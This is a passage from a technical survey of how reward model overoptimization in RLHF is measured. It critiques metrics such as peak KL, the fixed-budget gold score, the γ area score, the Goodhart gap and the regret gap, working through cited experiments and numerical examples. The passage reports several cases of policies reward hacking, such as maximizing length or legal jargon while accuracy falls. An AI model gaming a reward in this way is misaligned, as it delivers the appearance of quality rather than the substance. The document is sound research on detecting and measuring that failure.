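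The study tested rubric dropout, which leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the same superficial trick isn't rewarded every time. It compared runs by both their peak gold score and their average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and policy size | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score (%) | Average over steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 8B | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
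| Science, 8B | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science, 8B | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | None | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Science, 4B | 30% | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| Science, 4B | 50% | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| Medical, 8B | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, 8B | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical, 8B | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |

On the science task, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and averaged 50.4% in the late window. By then, all of its responses ran to the length limit. Dropping half the criteria raised the peak by 2.3 points and the late average by 7. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, dropping 30% of the criteria gave the lowest peak but the highest late average.

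The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy evaluations, so some of its lead over the late average is luck, but luck can't explain a 17-point gap. The differences between methods are less certain, because nearly every row comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, using the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped, and got late averages of 23.1% and 26.2%. The one- and two-point differences on the medical task could be chance. The science result is stronger, because dropout improved the late average at all three policy sizes they tried.

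A late average has its own weakness, because it depends on the window. Yang and colleagues fixed the window because the damage grows with training, so comparing final checkpoints would have penalized longer runs. But a policy that simply learns more slowly will also have declined less by step 600. To check for this, they extended the 8-billion-parameter runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout to two passes through the training data, and the gap between them persisted.

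The peak gold score is the right measure for a developer who can monitor gold scores and keep the best checkpoint. A developer who trains for a fixed time without them will end up with a gold score closer to the average late in training.

### Fixing the amount of optimization in advance

The fixed-budget gold score is the main alternative to the peak. Researchers choose one amount of optimization, such as best-of-16, before they see the curve, and report the gold reward there. This avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the highest point. The score requires only one point and no fitted formula, and a developer can optimize to that point without any gold scores. If the gold reward has already begun to fall by then, the score includes the loss.

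This makes it practical to compare many reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) generated 16 responses per prompt from one policy on seven benchmarks, covering skills such as math, coding and factual recall. It then graded the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. All the reward models scored the same responses, so adding another model required no new generation. Gao and colleagues likewise used the gold reward at n = 1,000 when they compared reward models with different validation losses.

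In a smaller PPO experiment with 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues instead reported the score of the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. This peak score leaves out any later decline, and choosing among settings as well as checkpoints makes a high score more likely to be due to luck. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, report both the highest point of a best-of-n curve and its value at n = 32, which are equal if the curve hasn't started to fall.

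Fixing n also puts a ceiling on the average gain. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect selector would gain 1.77 on average from best-of-16. Reward model A gains 0.99, or 56% of that, and B gains 0.90, or 51%. The peak gold score has no such ceiling, because a perfect selector's gold reward keeps growing with n.

The choice of budget can change which reward model scores higher, as it does for A and B, whose curves cross. A score at a small budget also reveals little about overoptimization. At best-of-16, the initial slope adds 1.35 to A's gold reward and the bend subtracts only 0.37, so the score mostly reflects α. A score at a large budget reflects the bend more, but may measure a level of optimization that nobody intends to use.

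Reporting the gold reward at two budgets solves much of this problem. If the best-of-n formula holds, dividing each gold reward by its d gives two points on the line α − βd, which determine both coefficients and therefore the peak. The two scores remain meaningful even if the formula is wrong, because each directly measures quality at a level of optimization that a developer can choose.

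## How precisely can the KL at which gold reward peaks be located?

The peak KL is 6.25 nats for curve A and 16 nats for curve B. Developers like this measure because it looks like a safe budget. Below 6.25 nats, for example, optimizing harder against reward model A still raises gold reward. The peak KL also doesn't depend on the units of either reward.

Developers already cap the policy's divergence from a reference policy, which Aouad and colleagues describe as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. Their theory sets the cap near log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. Ten times as much data would then allow 2.3 more nats. But their proof assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data, so optimizing it harder never lowers the expected gold reward.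 The cap therefore marks where gains stop and doesn't predict where a decline would begin. Their experiments tested how the height of the peak grows with data, but not how its position changes.

Staying within the KL budget does not guarantee safety, because the peak KL describes the path that one optimizer took. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially while increasing KL very little.

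### The flat top

Gold reward barely changes near its peak, so a small error in gold reward becomes a large error in the peak's position. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at d instead of at the peak, d*, costs

β(d − d*)².

Suppose a study of curve A can't distinguish gold rewards less than 0.02 apart. It could then place the peak at any d within √(0.02/0.2) = 0.32 of the true value, 2.5. That range is 4.8 to 7.9 nats of KL, or about 320 to 7,600 responses per prompt.

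Dividing the loss by the peak gold score gives (d/d* − 1)², so the relative error in d* is the square root of the relative error in gold reward. An error of 0.02 is 1.6% of curve A's peak gold score, which makes d* uncertain by 12.6% and the peak KL by about 25% in either direction. Halving the error in gold reward takes four times as many prompts. Halving the range of possible d* requires cutting that error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many. RL curves are flatter near the peak, where the relative loss is about half of (d/d* − 1)², so the same 1.6% error leaves the peak KL uncertain by about 36%.

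These ranges are too wide if the errors at different values of n are positively correlated, because the position of the peak depends only on differences between points. For example, an unusually easy set of prompts raises the whole curve without moving the peak. This applies to Aouad and colleagues, who computed every point from the same prompts and responses and measured each prompt's gain from its own average at n = 1.

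If each gold reward has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.028. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, that falls to 0.006, and curve A's peak could lie between 5.4 and 7.2 nats, or between about 600 and 3,500 responses. Real correlations are higher for neighboring values of n than for distant ones, so a researcher can get a more realistic range by resampling the prompts many times, recomputing the whole curve each time and recording where it peaks.

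The flat top of the gold curve is a bigger problem for ranking reward models than for using them. A developer who stops at n = 320 with reward model A, instead of 1,400, loses only 0.02 in gold reward and saves more than three-quarters of the samples. For a ranking, the lowest KL at which gold reward reaches 95% of its peak would be easier to measure, because the curve is still rising there. On curve A, that KL is 3.8 nats. If the height of the peak is known, an error of 0.02 in gold reward puts the estimate between 3.5 and 4.2 nats, or about 85 to 170 responses.

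### Why fitted RL peaks are so sensitive

Under the RL formula, the peak KL is exp(2α/β − 2), which is about 55 nats when α/β is 3 and about 99 nats when α/β is 3.3. This 10% increase in the ratio raises the peak KL by 82%, whereas under the best-of-n formula it would raise it by 21%.

How much this matters depends on where the measurements stop. If they extend well past the peak, the data constrain its position directly. Errors in α and β then largely offset each other, and the flatness of the curve near the peak limits precision. If gold reward is still rising at the last checkpoint, the peak KL is an extrapolation that depends exponentially on α/β, which is poorly measured.

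Errors in the KL values also affect the KL at which gold reward appears to peak, but not the peak gold score. Raychev and colleagues could therefore report peak Elo ratings even though they set aside their KL curves.

### Curves that haven't turned

A study that stops at n = 1,024 never reaches curve B's peak, so it gives only a lower bound of 5.93 nats on the peak KL. Statisticians call such a value right-censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

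The bound should also allow for measurement error. On curve A, gold reward rises by 0.008 between n = 512 and n = 1,024, so with an uncertainty of 0.02 it would be unclear whether the curve had already peaked. A more cautious bound is the lowest KL at which gold reward comes within 0.02 of the highest value measured. For a study ending at n = 1,024, this puts the peak KL above 4.7 nats for A and 5.6 nats for B.

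Entering 5.93 nats as the peak would make the two reward models look equally robust and understate B's peak KL by ten nats. Extrapolating the peak from a fit is also imprecise. The two fits to curve B with β = 0.1 and β = 0.145 are barely distinguishable on best-of-16 data, but they put the peak at 16 and 8.6 nats. Even with data up to best-of-1024, a fit that peaks near 13 nats matches curve B about equally well. A researcher who reports an extrapolated peak should label it as extrapolated and also give the largest measured KL.

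A study can't average peak KLs when some are only lower bounds, but it can still report the median if fewer than half of the curves are unturned (gold reward has not yet peaked) and their lower bounds all exceed the median. An unturned curve ranks above any curve that peaked at a KL below its bound. Two unturned curves can't be ranked against each other, so the peak KL can't distinguish between reward models whose robustness keeps their curves from turning.

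### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues propose calculating the peak's position without fitting a formula to the curve. They define the hacking threshold as the largest amount of optimization beyond which gold reward is always lower, even though proxy reward and KL keep rising. But on a curve that rises and then keeps falling, every point after the peak also meets this condition, so the definition works only if it uses the smallest such amount, which is the peak.

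For best-of-n, the calculation starts from the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ of the selected response's position u in the proxy ranking, which runs from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average gold reward at position u, the expected gold reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for u below e^(−1/n), which is roughly 1 − 1/n, and positive above it. Raising n therefore moves probability from responses below that position to responses above it. At the peak, the resulting gain and loss in gold reward cancel. For a peak at n = 1,400, the balance depends on the gold rewards of the top 0.07% of responses, which is about six responses in a pool of 8,192. This is another reason late peaks are hard to locate.

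Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the condition with a gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. Gold reward then increases with proxy rank until the top 8% of responses and falls steeply after that. The expected gold reward under best-of-n is proportional to

n/((n + 12)(n + 13)).

Gold reward starts at 0.19, peaks at 0.68 and falls to 0.27 by n = 100. The condition puts the threshold at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, and gold reward is exactly the same at n = 12 and n = 13. Even without measurement error, the curve is flat near its peak, with gold reward staying within 5% of its maximum from n = 8 to n = 19.

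They derive similar conditions for two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed n, the threshold is the λ at which the covariance between the selected response's gold reward and proxy rank, computed within each pool of n draws, averages zero. Best-of-Poisson draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average proxy reward, so it closely approximates an ideal policy trained by RL with a KL penalty. Their HedgeTune algorithm converts proxy scores into ranks and solves the relevant condition numerically.

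### What peak KL means for each curve shape

The peak KL has its intended meaning only when gold reward rises and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues describe three other curve shapes, including a decline followed by a recovery, which they call reward grokking.

| Gold reward | Peak KL |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | No finite value, only a lower bound |
| Rises, then falls | The KL at the top of the curve |
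| Falls at once | Zero |
| Falls, then recovers | Zero if the curve ends below its starting point, otherwise a lower bound |

Measurements alone can't show that gold reward would keep rising forever, because the curve might still peak at a higher KL than was measured. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats an eventual decline as inevitable when developers optimize aggressively against an imperfect proxy with PPO or direct alignment methods. Under best-of-n, at least, a decline isn't inevitable, because an imperfect proxy can still rank responses correctly.

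If a curve falls and then recovers, its point of zero slope is the minimum, so a solver that looks only for zero slope would return the worst amount of optimization instead of the best. Checking that the curve falls on both sides of the answer catches this error. For best-of-n, the peak KL formula α²/(4β²) is valid only when both fitted coefficients are positive. With α = −0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, the curve falls from the start, but the formula still gives a peak KL of 1 nat.

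Khalaf and colleagues try to predict the shape of the gold reward curve from the two ends of the proxy ranking. They predict that the curve ends by rising or falling depending on whether gold reward rises or falls with proxy rank among the very best-ranked responses. This half of the rule, which uses the top of the ranking, is sound because best-of-n with a large n selects almost entirely from there.

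Under the other half of the rule, the lowest-ranked responses determine whether the curve starts by rising or falling. This can fail because best-of-n starts at n = 1, where every rank is equally likely. Suppose gold reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom 10% of the ranking and then falls steadily to 0 at the top. Under the rule, the curve should rise and then fall, but expected gold reward falls from the start, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 and 0.28 at n = 3.

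### Thresholds in practice

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy reward equal to the gold reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. Reversing only the top 5% was enough to cause overoptimization. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ scored 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, where the score is the probability that the selected summary's gold reward beats a random summary's by at least 10%. The size of the effect is not very surprising, because at n = 50 there is a 92% chance that at least one draw comes from the top 5%.

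The second experiment used trained reward models. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, with either no label noise or 25% noise. Four random seeds for each combination gave 32 proxies. Each scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, enough to reach a KL of 8.4 nats.

Some gold curves rose and then fell, and this pattern was clearer with noisy labels and less data. In other runs, gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all. For some proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, gold reward fell or stayed flat at low and middle n, then rose. The peak KL was therefore a meaningful budget for only some of these reward models. The late upturns are the least certain part of the curves, because at the largest n the estimate for each prompt depends on only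 a few top-ranked responses.

### Locating the peak by proxy reward

An earlier paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), located the peak by its proxy reward instead of its KL and called that value the "proxy point". Developers can see proxy reward throughout training, so they can stop at the proxy point without estimating KL. But proxy points are in each reward model's own units, so they can't be used as scores to compare reward models.

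They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two automatic rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply. The intent score checks whether a classifier assigns the two replies the same purpose, such as asking a question. Their gold score averaged six other measures of text quality and diversity. They chose these measures because optimizing the two rewards eventually lowered them, not because they modeled human preferences. When PPO optimized either reward alone, the gold score, averaged over five random seeds, rose and then fell.

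The proxy points moved when Moskovitz and colleagues considered both rewards together. They fitted a tenth-degree polynomial surface to the gold score as a function of the two rewards, and its highest point differed from the pair of points they had found separately. Policies trained toward the joint point also did better. The position of a reward model's peak therefore depends partly on what else the developers are optimizing.

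To use the points, they trained policies to hold each reward at its target, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, while staying close to the initial policy. Targets 10% lower or higher gave worse results. This supports the approach but tests its precision only coarsely, because 10% either side of 0.48 spans 0.43 to 0.53, which is wider than the full range of intent scores in their single-reward plot, about 0.44 to 0.50.

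The flat top of the gold reward curve also limits how precisely the peak can be located in proxy reward. If proxy reward grows in proportion to d, as Gao and colleagues found it roughly does, an error of 0.02 in curve A's gold reward leaves the proxy reward at the peak uncertain by about 13% either way. This is half the percentage uncertainty in KL only because KL is the square of d.

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs of 128,000 steps each. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that uses occasional gold scores to adjust the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps. It performed well, although one of the searches they show settled on a local maximum. They caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the search had a moderate chance of starting with a reasonable pair.

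*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single language-model-based reward model, as one of the baselines for its own technique. The researchers ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, located the proxy point each time and kept the most conservative one. The lowest of several estimates tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it provides a safety margin rather than an unbiased estimate of the peak. This margin sacrifices little gold reward because the curve is flat near its peak. On curve A, stopping 13% short of d* gives up less than 2% of the peak gold score.

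## What does the area between the proxy and gold curves measure?

The degree of overoptimization, γ, measures how far apart the proxy and gold curves lie. Kim and colleagues, who introduced it, fit the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), to both sets of scores, which gives a gold curve f and a proxy curve g. Then

γ = ∫₀ᴰ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᴰ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and D is the largest value of x measured. If the curves coincide, γ is zero. A higher γ counts against the reward model.

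Curves A and B describe only gold reward, so calculating γ for each also requires a proxy curve. Suppose the proxy reward equals d for both reward models, and the measurements stop at best-of-1024, where d is 2.435.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the proxy line | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Area under the gold curve | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Area between them | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| γ | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Reward model A is better by γ, but B is better by β, peak gold score and peak KL. The rankings differ because both reward models have the same proxy line, which lies above both gold curves. γ is then the area under the proxy line divided by the area under the gold curve, minus 1, so the reward model with the larger gold area always has the better γ. Gold area is the average gold reward over the measured range, multiplied by D. A's gold curve is higher than B's up to d = 2, which is 82% of the range, and most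 of B's advantage lies beyond the last measurement.

γ therefore behaves like an average of many fixed-budget gold scores, and it favors reward models that produce gains early. That may suit a developer who plans to use a moderate n. But it makes "degree of overoptimization" a misleading name, because γ can be high when further optimization never does any harm. A gold curve that follows 0.6d forever has a γ of 0.67 against the same proxy line, which is worse than A's, although A's gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and then falls. The proxy in this example promises more than it delivers at every level of optimization, and γ counts that shortfall in the same way as a decline.

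### The study behind γ

Kim and colleagues took 14 publicly available reward models that people already use for math, instead of training proxies on the gold model's labels. Nine give a whole response one score. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and the researchers combined the step scores with a geometric mean.

Two policies generated the responses, the math-specialized MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each produced 1,024 responses to each of the 500 high-school-level problems in the MATH500 benchmark, so every reward model had to score 512,000 responses per policy. Because this takes so much computation, Kim and colleagues use γ as a reference for judging benchmarks that need less, and don't propose it for routine use.

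They computed γ against two gold standards. One was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, the process reward model that picked the most correct answers in best-of-64. The other, which they call the oracle, was whether the selected answer was correct. These are some of the values for the MetaMATH policy:

| Reward model | γ against the gold model | γ against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.416 |
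| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.307 | 0.457 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.510 | 0.598 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.663 | 0.752 |
| beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 0.994 |

In the first row, the gold model scores a perfect 0 against itself but 0.416 against correct answers. A low γ against another reward model can therefore come partly from sharing that model's mistakes.

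### How the proxy's scale changes γ

Multiplying all of a proxy's scores by a positive constant doesn't affect which responses best-of-n selects, but it does change γ. If a proxy ranks responses perfectly but reports c times the gold reward, then g = cf and

γ = |c − 1|.

A perfect proxy gets a γ of 1, twice as bad as A's, if all its scores are doubled, and 0.5 if they are all halved. As the scale factor c approaches zero, γ approaches 1 for any proxy, good or bad, because the proxy curve flattens to zero and only the gold area remains in the numerator.

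The scale can also decide which of two reward models ranks first. Multiply all of reward model B's scores by 0.8, so that its proxy line starts with the same slope as its gold curve. B's γ drops from 0.57 to 0.25, well below A's 0.48, with no change in any response that B selects. A's proxy line already has the same starting slope as its gold curve. When the slopes match in this way,

γ = D/(3d* − D),

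where d* is the position of the gold peak. For a fixed D, this depends only on d*, so γ would rank reward models exactly as the peak KL does and add no information. With a common proxy line, it ranks them by gold area instead. The scaling rule is therefore a substantive part of the definition, and Kim and colleagues' paper doesn't give one.

Other studies do state their rules. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to fit a validation set of labels, while Aouad and colleagues divided each proxy's scores by their own standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation is easy to reproduce, but it removes most of the information in the proxy curve. If a proxy's scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 about 3.25, regardless of how good the reward model is. All such proxies therefore have the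 same curve. As long as that curve lies above the gold curves, γ ranks the reward models by the area under their gold curves, which a researcher could report directly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead handles scale by standardizing rewards so that two reward functions count as equal if optimizing them leads to the same ordering of policies. It then compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. It doesn't compare averages because the highest rewards have the most influence on optimization, and an average can hide disagreement there. But two distributions can match even when different responses receive the high scores. For example, if the gold rewards were symmetrically distributed, a proxy that ranked every response backwards could still have the same distribution.

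The proxy curve can also change while the gold curve stays the same. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their RL runs, adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold reward. On those curves, a stronger penalty would increase γ without making the policy any worse at that KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

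Fitting the proxy curve also adds error, because Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for it. With measurements at enough values of n, a researcher can avoid this error by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the areas instead of fitting a curve.

### Where the integral stops

γ also depends on D. Against the proxy line g = d, it equals

1/(α − 2βD/3) − 1

for as long as the gold area is positive. Increasing D gives β more weight, so a longer experiment is kinder to reward models whose curves bend late. A and B tie at D = 3, or 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 responses per prompt. Beyond that, B has the lower γ. A published γ therefore needs its D beside it, and two studies that stop at different values of n shouldn't compare theirs.

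The area also depends on whether the horizontal axis is KL or its square root. Kim and colleagues define x as the square root of KL, but they describe the upper limit of the integral as the largest KL, and in one passage of their appendix they call x itself the KL. Integrating over KL gives more weight to the later part of the curve than integrating over its square root. If we took the notation literally, with x as the square root and 5.93 as the upper limit, the fitted curves would extend to 35 nats, far past the data.

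| Integral | γ for A | γ for B |
|---|---|---|
| Over √KL, to best-of-16 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Over √KL, to best-of-1024 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Over √KL, to best-of-60,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Over KL, to best-of-1024 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Over √KL, with 5.93 as the limit | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The literal version is probably a notation error rather than what the researchers computed. But it would reverse the ranking of A and B, so anyone reproducing γ first has to determine which version the researchers used.

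### When the gold area is close to zero

If a gold curve rises and then falls below zero, the area below zero can cancel the area above it, leaving a net area of zero. For the best-of-n formula, this happens when D, the upper limit of integration, is three times d*, the distance at which the gold score peaks. Distance is the square root of KL, so this is nine times the KL at the peak. In practice, weak reward models can get near this point, but robust ones never do.

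Suppose two reward models both have α = 0.1, but the first has β = 0.06 and the second has β = 0.065. The second model's gold curve is lower everywhere beyond the origin. At best-of-1024, with the proxy line g = d, γ is 388 for the first model and −181 for the second. Ranking by lowest γ would put the worse model first, ahead of even A and B. Small measurement errors could move either model from one extreme to the other.

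Dividing by a quantity that can't be zero would fix this. One candidate is the area under the curve of a perfect selector, which always picks the response with the highest gold reward.

### What the published values suggest

Kim and colleagues may have calculated something close to that. In best-of-64 with the MetaMATH policy, the weakest of their reward models, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, selected a correct answer for only 26.2% of problems, compared with 56.2% for the gold model. Its gold curve can't have risen much, so the area under it should be very small and γ should be very large or negative. But the published γ is 0.994, and the highest value across all reward models, both policies and both gold standards is 1.018.

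Values that level off near 1 make sense if both curves are in gold units, with f the gold reward when the gold standard selects the response and g the gold reward when the proxy selects it. A useless proxy leaves g near zero, so the gap is the whole area under f and γ is about 1. It exceeds 1 only if selection does harm. The description of the procedure partly supports this reading, because Kim and colleagues plot the gold reward, or the correctness, of the response the proxy selected. But they explain γ as showing how well the proxy reward aligns with the true reward, which fits the usual reading of γ as a comparison of proxy scores with gold scores. Their released code should show which version produced the numbers.

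The gold-unit version would be the better score. It doesn't depend on the proxy's scale, it needs no fit to proxy scores, and its denominator is the same for every reward model tested on the same policy. If a perfect selector gains 1.41d, the most the normal model allows, the score is 0.52 for A and 0.55 for B. It still favors early gains and depends on D.

With the Llama policy, the published γ against the gold model is 0.567 times γ against correct answers, to within rounding, for 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold model. With the MetaMATH policy, the ratio varies from 0.67 to 1.00. Two separately measured gold standards would be very unlikely to produce a constant ratio across a dozen reward models. One of the Llama columns may be a rescaled copy of the other, so the agreement between them shouldn't count as independent evidence.

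Frick and colleagues use a gap that is unambiguously in gold units. For each prompt, they take the true score of the response the reward model selects from up to 32 and subtract the true score of the best response available. They then average the squared differences over all prompts. If answers are either right or wrong, the result is the share of prompts for which the pool contained a right answer but the reward model selected a wrong one.

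This kind of gap measures how much less gold reward a reward model obtains than a perfect selector would, and it can widen while gold reward is still rising. If gold rewards are normally distributed, reward model A's shortfall grows from 0.78 at best-of-16 to 2.0 at best-of-1024, even though its gold reward rises from 0.99 to 1.25. Frick and colleagues sensibly report the gap alongside their peak and fixed-budget scores.

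### The area under the Goodhart gap

Two later papers measure the gap between proxy and true reward over training instead of over KL. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by its absolute value at the start of training plus a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. The Goodhart gap is the normalized proxy reward minus the normalized true reward. The summary score, AUGC, adds up this gap over the training steps where it is positive, so unlike γ, it ignores any stretch where the proxy understates the improvement.

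Sahoo and colleagues tested whether cautious early training protects a policy from reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three settings of the coefficient meant to keep a policy close to its starting point. They then optimized each policy against the average score of three small reward models, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as the true reward. AUGC was 31.1 at the least cautious setting, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the most cautious. The researchers conclude that caution in the first stage makes hacking worse in the second.

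The normalization makes this hard to accept. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so dividing by its initial score gives a result that depends on where zero happens to be. Suppose the average proxy score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The normalized rewards are 3 and 1.2, and the gap is 1.8. If we add 10 to every proxy score, the normalized proxy reward becomes 1.10 and the gap becomes −0.10, which adds nothing to AUGC.

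Initial values near zero cause a worse problem. At the least cautious setting, the Goodhart gap fell as low as −3 million. An initial accuracy of exactly zero could produce that number, because dividing a later accuracy of 36% by the tiny constant, about 0.00000012, gives a normalized true reward of 3 million. In that case, the huge negative gap would reflect improvement on the math problems. AUGC would discard it, and the least cautious setting could get the lowest score because of its denominator rather than because it hacked less. The gap was negative for most of training, which the paper interprets as the proxy overestimating performance, but by the paper's own definition a negative gap means the proxy underestimates it.

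Because AUGC counts only positive values, random noise adds to the total and never subtracts from it. If the gap were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would contribute 0.4 per step on average, or 40 over 100 steps. AUGC also grows with the length of the run because it isn't divided by the number of steps. The evidence for the trend is three values in increasing order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

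### Subtracting the initial gap

Wahi argues that raw gaps can't be compared across unrelated benchmarks without calibration, because the proxy reward minus the true reward changes if someone rescales the proxy or adds a constant to it. Wahi suggests also reporting the gap minus its value under the initial policy, which distinguishes errors present at the start from errors that optimization amplified. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, this adjusted gap is correctly 0.

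The remedy corrects only for the offset, not for a difference in units. If the proxy is twice the true reward, it still ranks everything correctly, but the adjusted gap grows by one unit for every unit of real improvement. Wahi recommends reporting both rewards separately, whichever gap a study uses.

The regret gap tries to deal with the units as well. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, define it as

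[P(t) − P(0)] − k[T(t) − T(0)],

where P(t) and T(t) are the smoothed proxy and true rewards at step t. The factor k is an exchange rate between the two scales. It is the slope of a regression of proxy reward on true reward over the first 10% of training, when the two are supposed to rise together. A positive regret gap then means that the proxy has gained more than the early exchange rate would justify.

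Their proxy was a formula rather than a trained reward model, and it rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length whether or not the answer was correct. They used it to train Qwen3-8B on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions with GRPO, an RL method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over a single training run, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, the true reward stayed near zero, and the regret gap ended at 1.097.

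That figure is in the proxy's units. Multiplying the proxy by ten would multiply both k and the regret gap by ten, so the exchange rate k doesn't make the score comparable between proxies. The assumption behind k also looks doubtful here, because accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell while the proxy reward rose. It was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, all within the first 10%. Noise in the true reward also biases a regression slope like k toward zero, and when k is zero the regret gap equals the proxy's gain.

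In this experiment, the choice of true reward hid most of the damage. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The policy had learned to write until it hit the length limit, and the answer was supposed to come last. But under the paper's scoring rule, an unanswered question scores 0 and random guessing on yes-or-no questions also averages 0, so the average true reward on the test questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03.

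## Are scores comparable across policies, optimizers and gold standards?

People use a robustness score to describe a reward model, but the score can change when the policy, optimizer or gold standard changes, even if the reward model stays the same. Choosing among reward models tested in a single experiment only requires their ranking to carry over to a new setting, while comparing scores from two papers requires the values to carry over too.

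### Larger and smaller policies

Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most visibly under best-of-n. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much faster. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

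The larger policy had also moved less in KL after the same number of RL steps. One hypothesis is that a larger policy models the human demonstrations it learned from more accurately, but puts no more pressure on the reward model than a smaller one does.

If this result holds generally, peak KL is comparable across policy sizes but the other scores aren't. If a larger policy gains 20% less gold reward than curve A at every KL, with the same gap between proxy and gold reward, α falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and β from 0.2 to 0.16. The peak stays at 6.25 nats, but the peak gold score drops from 1.25 to 1.00. With measurements up to best-of-1024, γ (the area between the curves relative to the gold area) rises from 0.48 to 0.60, because the gap is the same and the gold area is smaller. With the larger policy, the same reward model looks more robust by β, less robust by peak gold score and γ, and unchanged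 by peak KL.

The result comes from only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that a closer study might find trends they missed. Later researchers have relied on it. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* cites it to help justify the choice of policy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how alignment problems change with model size, describes the dependence on policy size as weak. It also cites Rafailov and colleagues' finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That experiment had no separate reward model, so it can't show what happens when only the policy grows.

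Two studies from 2026 cover more sizes. Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 4-billion-parameter reward models that compare two stories. The answer-only reward model outputs its verdict immediately, while the thinking version generates a chain of reasoning first. With the thinking version, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the largest around step 130.

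This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but the peaks are measured in training steps, and the study has no reliable KL values. If the largest policy moved further from its starting point with each step, all four policies could have peaked at a similar KL. The curves also aren't averages over several random seeds.

A clearer problem for comparing scores is that the advantage of one reward model over the other depended on the policy:

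| Policy size | Answer-only lead in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
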